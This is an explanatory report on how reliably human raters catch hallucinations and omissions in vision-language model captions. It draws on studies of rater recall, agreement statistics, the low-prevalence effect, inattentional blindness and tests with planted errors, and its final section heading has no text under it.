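# How reliably people check what AI models say about images, charts, documents and video

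## How people check model outputs against images and video

A vision-language model takes images or video and text as input and answers in text. People use such models to caption photographs, answer questions about a chart or a scanned form, and describe what happens in a recording. *Hallucination in Multimodal Foundation Models* (Guo, Lan and colleagues, 2026) divides the usual design into three parts. An image encoder cuts the picture into patches and turns them into lists of numbers, a connecting module maps those numbers into a form that a language model can process, and the language model produces the answer word by word. Errors can start in any of these parts. The connector translates imperfectly between two very different kinds of data, the training captions often contain mistakes, and a language model trained on huge amounts of text can produce a likely detail where the picture shows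 an unlikely one. False sentences usually read as fluently as true ones, so someone has to check the answer against the picture.

The person who checks a model's output is often a rater, someone paid or recruited to judge, label or correct it. Developers train models on raters' corrections and their preferences between answers. Researchers use raters' labels as the answer key for benchmarks, and companies have people audit samples of a deployed system's output. *DT2IT-MRM* (2026) lists weaknesses of human preference data and its alternatives: human annotation is slow, expensive and inconsistent between annotators; feedback from another model can favour an answer for its position or style; and rules that check only the final answer ignore bad reasoning behind it. Researchers still tend to test the automatic methods against human labels, so if raters miss an error in a benchmark, it counts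 as a correct statement and a detector that finds it loses points.

### What counts as a visual error

A visual hallucination is a statement in a model's output that the image, document or video contradicts or does not support. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) gives an early example, in which a model captioned a photograph of a woman on the phone and described her as sitting on a bench that was not there. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) sorts such errors by scale, from the object (apples described as peaches) to its attributes (a clock given the wrong shape or colour) to the whole scene (a thing placed to the right of another when it is on the left). The survey puts clashes with world knowledge in a separate class, such as a model identifying the Louvre as the Egyptian pyramids.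 A rater has to know the building to catch that error, however closely they look at the image.

An omission is a true detail that the model left out. Rohrbach and colleagues separate omissions from hallucinations because captions are summaries, which nobody expects to list every object. Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, likewise had annotators judge whether the text was true of the image and ignore how much of the image it covered. *VIGIL* (2026), a study of models that produce images, does count a missing object as a hallucination, which makes sense when the user's instructions required that object. A description can contain few mistakes and still omit a lot. Ananthram, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2025), in *PoSh*, had art history students mark mistakes and omissions separately in model descriptions of artworks. Most of the models made few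 mistakes, but the best of them covered only about half of the visual information in the museum's own descriptions.

How annotators label borderline sentences depends on their guidelines. Mickus and colleagues told annotators to mark factual claims that the image cannot verify, but not expressions of uncertainty such as "it looks like". In *HalDec-Bench*, Saito, Shinoda and colleagues (2026) gave annotators a third label, "unknown", for objects too small to recognise and for things no picture shows, such as a smell, and excluded those sentences from the scoring. A caption that mentions the smell of fresh bread would contain an error under Mickus and colleagues' guidelines but would be left out of Saito and colleagues' scoring. This difference alone makes error rates from different datasets hard to compare.

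### The steps of a check

Suppose a model captions a photograph of a street like this (the example is invented):

*Two women in red jackets sit outside a bakery while a dog sleeps under their table. A chalkboard by the door offers soup for $6. There are no bicycles in the street.*

Four details are wrong. One jacket is brown, the dog's eyes are open, the soup costs $8, and a bicycle leans against a wall at the far left, half behind a van.

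**Splitting the text.** Raters check one grounded claim at a time, meaning a single statement they can compare with a particular part of the image, document or video. The opening sentence makes about ten: there are two people, they are women, each of the two jackets is red, they are sitting, they are outside the building, it is a bakery, there is a dog, it is under the table, it is asleep. A rater who reads the sentence as "two women and a dog" will approve it after one glance and miss that one jacket is brown. Written guidelines are meant to prevent this. The annotators in *Contextualized Evaluation of Vision Language Models through Dynamic, Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) had to go through every sentence and verify the objects and their number, then colours, positions and actions, then any text visible in the scene. Ananthram and colleagues asked their students to read each description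 once in full and mark mistakes only on a second reading.

Raters have to find the evidence before they can check a claim, and most claims give a hint about where to look. A claim such as "there are no bicycles in the street" gives no hint, so the rater has to search the whole street and can miss a bicycle by skipping the left edge. In video, the rater must also find where the relevant moment starts and ends, a task known as temporal localization. A claim such as "she locks the door before she answers the phone" requires finding two moments. People are also bad at knowing where they have looked. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* (Wu and Wolfe, 2019) describes an experiment in which viewers studied a scene for three seconds and then clicked on the places where they thought they had looked. They did no better than when they guessed where someone else would have looked. A rater who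 sincerely reports having checked the whole image may therefore be wrong.

Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how people compare sentences with pictures, using very simple material such as a star above a cross and a sentence about which is on top. *The Role of Predictability During Negation Processing in Truth-Value Judgment Tasks* recounts Clark and Chase's 1972 model, in which people put the sentence and the picture into a common mental format and match the two piece by piece. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Negative Sentences*, note that in virtually all such experiments people take longer to judge a positive sentence false than to judge it true. With negative sentences, many people take an extra step, testing the positive version and then reversing the answer. These experiments are limited evidence about how people check 300-word captions, but they suggest that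 false and negated claims take slightly more work to check than a hurried rater may want to do. In the street photograph, a rater with "$6" fresh in mind may look straight at the chalkboard and read the 8 as a 6.

**Deciding.** The rater sees that the dog's eyes are open but accepts "sleeps" because the dog is lying down and the word seems close enough. A rater can also reject a correct description, for example by marking "bakery" as false because no bread is visible in the window, even though the sign above the door confirms it.

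Eye tracking gives a rough idea of how misses divide among the last three steps. Wu and Wolfe report a study of clinicians who searched chest X-rays for lung nodules. In about 30% of the misses, the clinician never looked at the nodule. In 25% they looked at it briefly, and in 45% they looked at it long or repeatedly but still did not report it. The proportions may well differ for captions, since a caption names the thing to check. Still, 70% of those misses happened after the clinician had looked in the right place, so having raters look at more of the image would address only part of the problem.

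### Recall, precision and the effect of length

Take 1,000 claims of which 50 are false. Rater recall is the share of those 50 errors that a rater flags. A false alarm is a correct claim that the rater flags as wrong, and precision is the share of all the rater's flags that fall on real errors. An error rate of 5% is not far-fetched. In the data of Saito and colleagues, 16.8 thousand of 104.3 thousand sentences were wrong, with rates from 26.6% for the captioning model ShareGPT down to 6.5% for GPT-5. (Those are rates per sentence. A sentence usually holds several claims, so the rate per claim is lower.)

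When only 50 of 1,000 claims are wrong, overall accuracy reveals little about how well a rater finds errors. A rater who flags nothing is right about 95% of the claims but has a recall of zero. A rater who judges each claim correctly with probability 0.95 will catch 47 or 48 of the 50 errors but will also flag 47 or 48 of the 950 correct claims, so half of the flags will be wrong. *Real-World Summarization*, a 2025 study of text summaries without images, found precision about this low in practice. When experts rechecked a sample of the passages that annotators had marked as errors, they found no error in slightly over half of them.

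Length makes matters worse. If a caption makes 20 claims and a rater judges each correctly with probability 0.95, independently of the others, the chance of getting all 20 right is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times:

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

So the rater checks only 36% of such captions without a mistake. To get 95% of them entirely right, the rater would need to judge about 99.7% of claims correctly. Dense captions, which are often 100 to 400 words long, can make far more than 20 claims. The museum descriptions that Ananthram and colleagues used as references average 251 words and mention 161 objects, attributes and relations. Even a rater who is 99% accurate on each item would have about a 20% chance of getting all 161 right.

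The 36% figure depends on the assumption that a rater's slips are independent. If they come in bunches, say late in a shift, they affect fewer captions and the share of flawless checks rises above 36%, though the average stays at one slip per caption.

### Why agreement is not recall

Researchers seldom know where all the errors are, so they often report agreement instead: how often independent raters give the same label. Raw agreement flatters raters when errors are rare, because two people who flag almost nothing will agree almost always. The usual remedy is a correction for chance, such as Cohen's kappa:

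κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Krippendorff's alpha is based on the same idea and can handle more than two raters.

Neither correction makes agreement a measure of recall. If two raters each flag 25 of the 50 errors in the earlier example of 1,000 claims, with no false alarms, each has a recall of 50%, whichever 25 they flag. Their agreement depends entirely on how many of the same errors they flag.

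| Errors that both raters flag | Raw agreement | Kappa | Recall of each rater | Recall of the two combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 25 | 100% | 1.00 | 50% | 50% |
| About half of the 25 | 97.5% | 0.49 | 50% | 75% |
| None | 95% | −0.03 | 50% | 100% |

The pair of raters with perfect agreement leaves 25 errors in the data, while the pair with the worst agreement leaves none. High agreement shows that raters apply the same standard, but it can't reveal errors they both missed.

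It is plausible that two raters would miss the same details, because some things are hard to see. Li, Hulleman and Wolfe (2024), in *Errors in visual search*, showed people the same displays of letters twice and asked them to find a T among Ls. If misses were random, the share of targets missed both times would equal the two miss rates multiplied together. That held for clear letters on a plain background. On a noisy background, people missed the same target both times more often than chance would predict, and these repeated misses were concentrated among faint letters. The experiment compared each person's first and second attempts, so it is only indirect evidence about two different raters. But if faintness makes one person miss a detail repeatedly, a second person will probably tend to miss it too.

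Agreement also depends on what raters are asked to judge. Mickus and colleagues measured it separately for whether a response contains an error, the type of error, and the exact words at fault. In one of their examples, a model described a black sheep as grazing. All three annotators marked invented content, but one highlighted four short phrases, another highlighted two longer stretches, and the third highlighted the entire answer.

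Many projects add adjudication, a further review that settles disagreements. In *VIGIL*, two people annotated every sample independently and a third resolved the discrepancies. This helps with errors that only one rater caught, but an adjudicator who sees only the disagreements will never see the 25 errors that both raters missed. Researchers can measure recall by planting errors at known places or by adding a different kind of checker. For *JuICE* (2026), a dataset of cultural and linguistic errors in text, two native speakers and two language models marked each response in parallel, and the speakers then ruled on the models' suggestions. This can expose some errors that the speakers missed, but not those that all four missed.

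### Ranking whole answers and correcting segments

Raters can give their judgements in two main forms. In pairwise ranking, the rater says which of two whole responses is better, and sometimes in what respect, as the guidelines of *Omni-Reward* (2025) require. The ranking doesn't show where the errors are, whether the better response is free of them, or what the right answer would have been. When the two responses have different flaws, the rater has to weigh, for example, a wrong colour against a wrong count. In segment-level correction, which Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) proposed in *RLHF-V*, the rater rewrites only the faulty words. The corrections show where the rater found errors and what should replace them, but not whether the rater checked the words left unchanged. Marking exact words also takes time. In the study by Ananthram and colleagues, students needed an average of 5 minutes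 to compare two descriptions and 18 minutes to mark the mistakes and omissions in one, without rewriting anything. Their rankings on mistakes had an alpha of 0.51, which is moderate agreement. A museum expert also annotated 20 of the same tasks, which allows a rough check on recall for the marked passages. The students had marked about 65% of the mistakes that the expert marked and 93% of the omissions.

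## Laboratory experiments on what viewers overlook

When captions are good, a rater mostly confirms true claims. Vision scientists have long studied a similar task, in which people search for something that is rarely there, such as a weapon in a bag or a tumour in a scan. The scientists know the right answer for every image, so they can measure misses directly. The main difference is that a searcher has to scan the whole image, while a rater usually learns from the caption what to look for and roughly where.

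### Rare targets

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, showed people overlapping, semi-transparent photographs of objects, a bit like an X-rayed suitcase, and asked whether there was a tool among them. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did and 30% when one in a hundred did. Psychologists call this rise in misses the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, found that it affects professionals too.

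Viewers also seem more likely to miss kinds of targets that rarely appear. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searched for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A rater who is used to catching wrong colours might therefore overlook an unusual error, such as a misread date on a coin.

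*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out what changes when targets become rare. Rarity made people's criterion, which is how much evidence they want before reporting a target, much stricter (a standardised difference of 1.80, which is very large). It had no reliable effect on their sensitivity, which is how well they can tell targets from other things. Smaller studies tended to report bigger shifts in the criterion, so publication bias may have inflated the 1.80.

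A stricter criterion can be perfectly sensible. Imagine a rater who gets an impression of "wrongness" from each claim. The impressions from true claims and from false claims follow two bell curves of equal width, whose centres lie d′ = 2.5 standard deviations apart (an invented figure). If a share p of the claims is false, the rater makes the fewest mistakes overall by flagging every claim whose impression lies above

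x = d′/2 + ln((1 − p)/p)/d′

where x is the distance from the centre of the curve for true claims. The results look like this:

| False claims per 1,000 | Share of false claims missed | Share of true claims flagged | Errors left after checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 11% | 11% | 53 |
| 200 | 24% | 4% | 49 |
| 50 | 47% | 0.8% | 24 |
| 10 | 72% | 0.1% | 7 |

A better model leaves fewer errors in the checked text, even though the rater misses a larger share of them. But the gain can be small. Cutting the model's false claims from 500 to 200 removes only about 4 errors from the final text. Real searchers seem to adjust less than this ideal rater. People in the 2005 experiment missed 30% of the rarest tools, while the ideal rater would miss 72%.

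Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in studies where people learned after every trial whether they were right, which most raters never do. In categorisation tasks without feedback, the effect can reverse, with people widening a category to include borderline cases as it gets rarer. A rater who sees few clear errors might start flagging the word "sleeps" in a description of a dog that is merely lying down. For raters who work without feedback, the laboratory figures therefore probably overstate the misses, and false alarms could be the bigger problem for vaguely worded claims.

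### Slower and more realistic tasks

People may notice some of the targets they are recorded as missing but press the wrong key. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) had 20 young adults search 1,400 displays for a tool. Half of them had a key for reversing their previous answer. When 50% of displays contained a tool, people without the key missed 10% of the tools and people with it missed 4%. The miss rates were 19% and 10% when 10% of displays contained a tool, and 31% and 10% when 2% did. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people had often noticed the tool but pressed "absent" out of habit. Responses took under three seconds on average, and they doubted that radiologists, who spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, make the same mistake. If this mistake explained the whole effect, it would be of little concern for a rater who spends minutes on a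 caption and can change earlier answers.

Radiologists also seem to miss more cancers when cancers are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that only about 1% of all cases had cancer. The 14 radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half of the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. They also knew that the second session was an experiment, but it is hard to see why they would try harder there than with what they took to be real patients. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no effect of prevalence on searches for lesions, even among novices, possibly because the task was easy.

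*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) is probably the most relevant work for raters. Its annotators judged whether single white blood cells were cancerous. They didn't have to search for anything, like a rater who has already found the jacket and only has to decide whether it is red. The effect still appeared. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, students missed 51.1% of them on average. Majority votes of seven students did slightly worse than individuals, because voting amplifies whichever answer most people give, and here that answer was more often wrong than right.

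Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment with 290 people on a medical labelling platform. In every group, 20% of the unlabelled cells were cancerous. Some participants got feedback on a separate set of cells with the same 20% share, and individuals in these groups missed roughly 35 to 40% of the cancerous cells. When participants gave yes-or-no answers, the combined labels of nine people missed 28%, and image classifiers trained on those labels missed 24%. Other participants got feedback on a set in which half of the cells were cancerous. They missed fewer cancerous cells but raised more false alarms.

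This fits earlier attempts at a remedy. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and his co-workers tried several, including slower responses and working in pairs, but only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* found that scattering known targets through the work also helped, but mainly for targets of the same kind. Adding captions with wrong colours to a rater's queue might therefore do little to help the rater catch wrong counts. *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy* tested a simpler remedy. In three experiments with about 40 adults each, people had to pick the item most similar to the target on every trial, whether or not the target was present, and the effect shrank greatly. The equivalent for captions would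 be to ask raters which claim is most likely to be wrong, but this is untested.

### After the first error

Radiologists have known for more than 50 years that finding one abnormality makes the next one easier to miss. They call this "satisfaction of search", though psychologists now often prefer "subsequent search misses". Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021) review both lines of work in *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”*. The older name implies that people stop looking once they have found something. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* credits Berbaum and co-workers with showing that this explanation is wrong. However, in *Satisfaction of search*, Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026) have since found evidence of early stopping when people looked for faint faces hidden in photographs of natural scenes.

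The size of the effect is also in dispute. Becker, Anderson and Brascamp (2020), in *A novel, unbiased approach to evaluating subsequent search misses*, showed that the usual calculation can show an effect when none exists. Suppose people find any single target 80% of the time, and finding one has no influence on finding another. In images with two targets, they find both 64% of the time and at least one 96% of the time. If a researcher counts only the images where people found at least one target, the rate for finding the other is 64/96 = 67%, which looks like a drop from 80%. When Becker and colleagues corrected for this bias in two of their own data sets, the effect was no longer significant.

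For captions, satisfaction of search predicts that a rater who has just caught the brown jacket error is more likely to miss the $6 soup error. The prediction seems weaker than in radiology, because a radiologist doesn't know how many abnormalities there are, whereas a rater checking a caption claim by claim still has the soup claim left to read. Early stopping is a more plausible risk in pairwise ranking, where one glaring error may be enough to decide which response is worse.

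### Things outside the rater's attention

Inattentional blindness means failing to notice something in plain view while attending to something else. Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked radiologists to search CT images for lung nodules and put a picture of a gorilla into one of the scans. According to *Role of AI in diagnostic imaging error reduction*, 83% of the radiologists did not report the gorilla. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* lists five such studies in radiology. Unlike the gorilla, the unexpected object in some of them was a real medical finding, such as a large breast mass.

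Expertise doesn't necessarily stop people from overlooking things. Robson and Tangen (2023), in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, found that professional fingerprint analysts missed a large gorilla in a print more often than novices did, and interpreted this as a sign that experts filter out irrelevant detail. That explanation fits less well with an experiment described in *The Dynamic and Fragile Nature of Eyewitness Memory Formation*, in which people saw photographs of roads for 1.5 seconds and judged whether it was safe to drive. One in ten did not report a child running toward the road, and over half failed to see a person standing close to it.

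For a rater, the equivalent of the gorilla is something the caption omits. A rater checking what the caption says about the two women, the bakery and the dog might never notice smoke coming from an upstairs window. Inattentional blindness therefore gives much more reason to expect raters to miss omissions than to miss false claims. Asking raters to look for omissions may be enough to prevent this. The students in Ananthram and colleagues' study had that instruction, and they marked nearly all the omissions that the expert marked.

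In an experiment in *How did I miss that?*, people missed 4% of targets when they knew the specific item to look for and 35% when they knew only its category. Most claims in a caption are like the specific items, in that they tell the rater what to look for. But a rater who looks for "two women in red jackets" will find the women immediately and can then easily skip checking the colour of their jackets.

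Change blindness is the failure to notice that part of a scene has changed, typically when the viewer was attending to something else. It matters for claims about video, such as "the cup stays on the table throughout". A rater can look directly at the table at the start and at the end and not notice that someone has swapped the cup. The caption also helps here, because it mentions the cup and so gives the rater a specific object to compare. If the caption leaves out both the cup and the swap, the rater doesn't have this help.

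### Long sessions

In Norman Mackworth's classic 1948 vigilance experiment, observers watched a clock hand for two hours and reported each double jump. Detection fell by 10 to 15% within the first half hour, according to Vivian Voss's personal blog. In such tasks the signal disappears quickly, so a brief lapse is enough to miss it. A photograph and its caption stay on the screen, so a rater can look again. Mackworth's figures are therefore a poor guide to how well people check captions, but may be a fair one for video that a rater watches once at normal speed.

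Attention can drift with still images too. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that were present on either 10% or 50% of trials. They attributed most misses of the rare targets to mind wandering. Double checking should help with such lapses, since two raters are unlikely to lose focus on the same claim. Adding raters helps much less when they share a reluctance to flag things, as Epping and colleagues' students did.

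### Tests with AI outputs

Together, these experiments suggest that as models make fewer errors, raters will miss a larger share of those that remain. Captioning models have improved enough for this to matter. Researchers could test it by planting the same errors in batches of captions with different overall error rates and comparing how many of the planted errors raters catch. No such experiment appears to have been published.

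The closest study is *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024). Online participants looked for a T among L-like shapes, with help from a simulated AI model that drew a box around any T it "detected". A box around an L resembles a false claim in a caption, because it shows the viewer exactly where to check. In an experiment with 208 participants, the model was right on 50% to 95% of trials, depending on their group. When the image contained no T, people almost always recognised a box around an L as a mistake if the model was often wrong, but they did so significantly less often at 95% accuracy than at 50%. However, each participant in the 95% group saw only two such images. A follow-up with 587 participants and accuracies of 70%, 80% and 90% found a trend in the same direction that was not significant, so the support for the prediction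 is fairly weak.

The same participants did much worse when the model overlooked a T. They found fewer of these than people without AI help, who found about 74%. What people believe about a model's error rate may matter as much as the rate itself. In the group with the 50% model, participants who overestimated its accuracy were right on 67% of the trials with model errors, compared with 85% for those who estimated it correctly.

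People are not very good at updating their beliefs about how reliable a model is. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) told 48 physicians and final-year medical students that an AI model for heart sounds was 96% accurate. They then let its accuracy fall from 90% to zero over 40 recordings. Afterwards, only 12.5% of participants mentioned without prompting that it had become less reliable. The study concerns sound and a model that gets worse, so it bears only indirectly on captions. But if people can miss accuracy falling to zero, a rater may also fail to notice that a new model makes different errors from the last one.

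People may also check less for economic reasons. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* presents theoretical work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that keeping people vigilant costs an organisation more when errors are rare. A rater paid per caption gains little from looking for an error that probably isn't there. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested a related idea on an AI reviewer that checked financial figures in AI-written drafts. When the reviewer had the true error rate, it looked up more figures as that rate rose. The result is not direct evidence about people, but the experiment would be easy to repeat with human raters and captions.

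## Tests with deliberately planted errors

To measure rater recall, researchers take a checked description, change a few details and record the changes. They mix the altered descriptions with unaltered ones, give them to raters who don't know which is which, and count the planted errors the raters flag and the false alarms they raise. For the street photograph, a researcher could change the price of the soup from $8 to $6 in a corrected caption and count how many raters notice.

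The figures from these tests are reliable only if the test items are well made. If a description still contains a mistake after being checked, a rater who correctly flags it is scored as raising a false alarm. Some planted changes also leave a sentence true. In *VALSE*, Parcalabescu, Cafagna and colleagues (2021) changed "some flowers" to "exactly one flower" rather than "a flower", because a vase with several flowers also contains a flower. And a planted error can sound so odd that raters spot it without looking at the picture.

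### One wrong noun in a short caption

In *FOIL it! Find One mismatch between Image and Language caption* (2017), Shekhar, Pezzelle and colleagues started from captions people had written for everyday photographs. In each caption they replaced one noun with another from the same category, such as "bicycle" with "motorcycle". They changed a noun only if it appeared in more than one person's caption for that photograph, so the object was probably easy to see. The replacement had to name something not listed in the photograph's labels. From the possible wrong captions for each photograph, they kept the one an image-captioning model rated most probable.

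The researchers asked 738 native English speakers to judge 984 captions, about half of them wrong, with three people per caption. A majority of the three recognised 94.5% of the wrong captions, but all three recognised only 78.9%. These percentages correspond to 493 wrong captions, of which all three raters caught 389, two caught 77, and one or none caught 27. The average rater caught between 89% and 91% of the errors and, by the same calculation, wrongly rejected 12 to 15% of the correct captions. A project with one rater per caption should expect results like these, not the better majority figures.

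If only 5% of the captions in a batch were wrong, about three-quarters of the flags from raters like these would be false alarms. The raters would probably also miss more of the errors, because people tend to overlook things that rarely appear (the low-prevalence effect).

Some of the judgments counted as rater mistakes were reasonable. When all three raters rejected an original caption, it was usually wrong. One such caption called a bicycle a motorcycle. Raters also rejected captions over typing errors, such as a "drown and white dog". All three accepted an altered caption that placed a cat next to an open keyboard instead of a laptop, which is understandable because a laptop has a keyboard.

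Parcalabescu and colleagues later repeated the test with 1,000 of these caption pairs and an easier task. Workers saw the right and wrong captions one above the other, with the differing words in bold. At least two of three workers chose only the right caption in 94.3% of cases, and all three did in 81.1%. That is almost the same as in the original test, even though workers no longer had to find the suspicious word themselves. The comparison is loose because workers in the new test could also answer "both", "neither" or "I cannot tell". Still, it suggests that doubtful items and careless answers caused many of the original misses, and that workers seldom overlooked the wrong noun.

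Noun swaps also seem to be among the easier errors to catch. When Parcalabescu and colleagues swapped prepositions instead, all three workers chose the right caption in only 52.3% of cases. Part of the drop comes from swaps that the image may not show to be wrong. One altered caption changes fruit on sale "in a market" to "outside a market", and a photograph of an open-air stall may not show which is right. Still, the 90% recall for nouns is a poor guide to how many wrong positions, counts or actions raters would catch.

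Another weakness is that the wrong caption can often be identified from the text alone. GPT-2, an early language model that cannot process images, gave the right caption a higher probability than the wrong one in 80.7% of the noun-swap pairs. However, GPT-2 could compare the two versions. A text-only model that Shekhar and colleagues trained to judge one caption at a time was right in 55.6% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. Raters who saw one caption at a time therefore probably needed the picture to catch most of these errors, but a test that shows both versions could easily overstate how well people compare text with images.

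### Wrong scores for teaching videos

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) planted wrong scores, such as a 5 for a badly designed slide, among those an AI judge had given to teaching videos. Twelve experts with teaching experience first watched 12 videos and scored each from 1 to 5 on ten aspects, including factual accuracy and pacing. In a second round, they saw the AI judge's scores and reasons, rated how much they agreed with each, and could change their own scores.

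Dong and colleagues altered 34 of the AI scores by at least two points. They warned the experts that the AI could be wrong but did not mention the alterations. Afterwards they excluded eight of the altered scores, leaving 26, because the experts had no clear consensus or because spotting the error required knowledge from outside the video.

An expert counted as catching a planted error if they chose one of the two lowest levels of agreement. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and raised false alarms on 10% of the correct AI scores. They caught 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. They caught undeserved praise (51%) somewhat more often than undeserved criticism (40%).

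These rates are much lower than those for the noun swaps, but quality scores leave far more room for opinion. Before the experts saw any AI scores, their own scores for the same aspect of the same video typically differed from the group's average by about a point. An AI score two points off may therefore look like a strict colleague's opinion. The reference scores also came from a single researcher, who had read the AI's comments. A wrong number of bicycles in a caption is much more clearly an error, so the 44% should not be applied to captions. The effect of error size seems more likely to carry over, since a rater who accepts $6 as the price of an $8 soup might well reject $80.

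Noticing an error rarely led to a revised rating. The experts changed their own scores in 21% of the cases with a planted error, compared with 17% of those with a correct AI score. Keeping their own score was often the sensible response to a bad AI score, because each expert had already rated the case without help. But when a rater edits an AI-written caption, an error that they notice but don't change stays in the text.

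In the study's most instructive error, which nobody had planted, a video on cell division placed the copying of DNA in the wrong phase. All 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct, though one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. The AI judge flagged the error. Dong and colleagues had excluded planted errors that required outside knowledge, so their test could not measure how often experts miss errors like this one. The exclusion is reasonable, since a test needs errors that a rater could in principle find, but it makes the remaining errors easier to find than those in real work.

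### Planted and natural errors in long captions

Planted errors are useful as stand-ins for the errors that models make by themselves, which this report calls natural errors. *DetailVerifyBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) allows a comparison of the two, though only for AI checkers. It uses 1,000 images, divided equally between screenshots, nature photographs, charts, film frames and posters. Gemini-3-Pro, a Google model, captioned each image in about 200 words on average.

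Annotators from a professional labelling company then corrected every factual error they found and left the rest of the wording unchanged. A program compared the text before and after correction and recorded the words that differed as natural errors. This saves annotators from marking errors separately, but it only works if they don't try to improve the style, because any other edit would also count as an error. The annotators checked each other's work, and any batch that scored below 97% in a final inspection went back for revision. Nature photographs had the lowest share of captions with errors, at 26%, while 90% of poster captions contained at least one.

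The company charged 17 yuan for a caption with errors and 12 yuan for one without. Wang and colleagues set the higher price to encourage careful checking. But if annotators were paid the same way, the extra 5 yuan would reward them for finding the first error in a caption but not for finding any more.

The corrected captions served as the starting point for planted errors:

1. An injector model changes details in the corrected caption, such as a colour, a count or a position, and marks the changes.
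2. A detector model receives the altered caption without the marks or the image, and tries to find the errors from the text alone.
3. A program removes the errors that the detector found, since nobody would need the image to catch them.
4. The injector learns which errors failed and why, and tries again.

GPT-5.2's score at finding the planted errors with access to the image fell from 0.63 before filtering to 0.43 after two rounds, and a third round made no further difference. The score is token-level F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision and recall, counted over words or parts of words.

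Even after this filtering, models found planted errors far more easily than natural ones:

| Model | Recall, natural errors | Recall, planted errors | F1, natural errors | F1, planted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.12 | 0.66 | 0.12 | 0.66 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.10 | 0.66 | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.16 | 0.70 | 0.13 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.07 | 0.45 |

Models from other developers show the same gap, so it is not just a matter of Gemini models overlooking their own mistakes. Errors that the annotators missed can't explain the gap either. If a model flags a real error that is not on record, its measured precision falls, but its recall of the errors the annotators found does not.

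Wang and colleagues suggest that planted errors are isolated changes to a clean text, whereas natural errors are linked to how the model produced the caption. The choice of details to alter probably matters too, because the injector mostly changed ones that Gemini-3-Pro had described correctly, and which a model could therefore make out. Natural errors occur where a model has already misread the image or guessed, and another model is likely to do the same. For example, the caption for one Mac screenshot listed a Safari icon in the dock. The icon is usually there but was missing from this image, and most models failed to notice.

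Models that found more planted errors still tended to find more natural ones, with a rank correlation of 0.86 for F1. So a test with planted errors may identify the better of two checkers while badly overstating how many errors either one catches.

Human scores are probably inflated too, but by less than the models' scores. The selection argument applies to people only to the extent that they find the same details hard as models do. Tiny print and half-hidden objects are hard for both. But models also misjudge things that people see at a glance, such as which of two actors stands on the left, and spatial errors were the most common kind in the captions of films and posters. Wang and colleagues did not measure how many planted errors people catch, and their natural errors are by definition ones that an annotator caught.

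In *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents*, Zhu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested people on natural errors. They picked 60 captions in which a small vision-language model had made a mistake, and took one false and one true sentence from each. The 27 participants saw a picture for six seconds. After it disappeared, they read a sentence one word at a time and judged whether it matched the picture. They were right 84% of the time overall, and 86% to 91% of the time on false sentences, depending on the type of error. This implies that they wrongly rejected about a fifth of the true sentences.

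That recall is close to the 90% for planted noun swaps, even though participants had to rely on memory. But Zhu and colleagues had chosen sentences that clearly contained an error, which removed most of the difficult cases. In Ananthram and colleagues' study of artworks, where nobody selected the errors for clarity, students marked only about 65% of the mistakes that the expert marked. Those descriptions were also much longer and the subject more specialised, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference comes from the errors being natural.

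A cleaner test would have the same raters check captions with both planted and natural errors, after several specialists had spent a long time identifying the natural ones. It could also include a third kind, false details written by hand, as in the dataset by Mickus and colleagues.

Zhu and colleagues also recorded participants' brain activity with electrodes on the scalp. When people caught a false word, their response differed clearly from the response to true words. When they missed it, the researchers found no reliable difference, and programs trained to tell the two responses apart did little better than guessing. In the searches that Fleck and Mitroff studied, by contrast, people often noticed the target but pressed the wrong key. A button for taking back an answer would do little to correct errors people never noticed. However, the sample was too small to rule out a weak response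 to the missed words.

### Hidden checks in paid labelling

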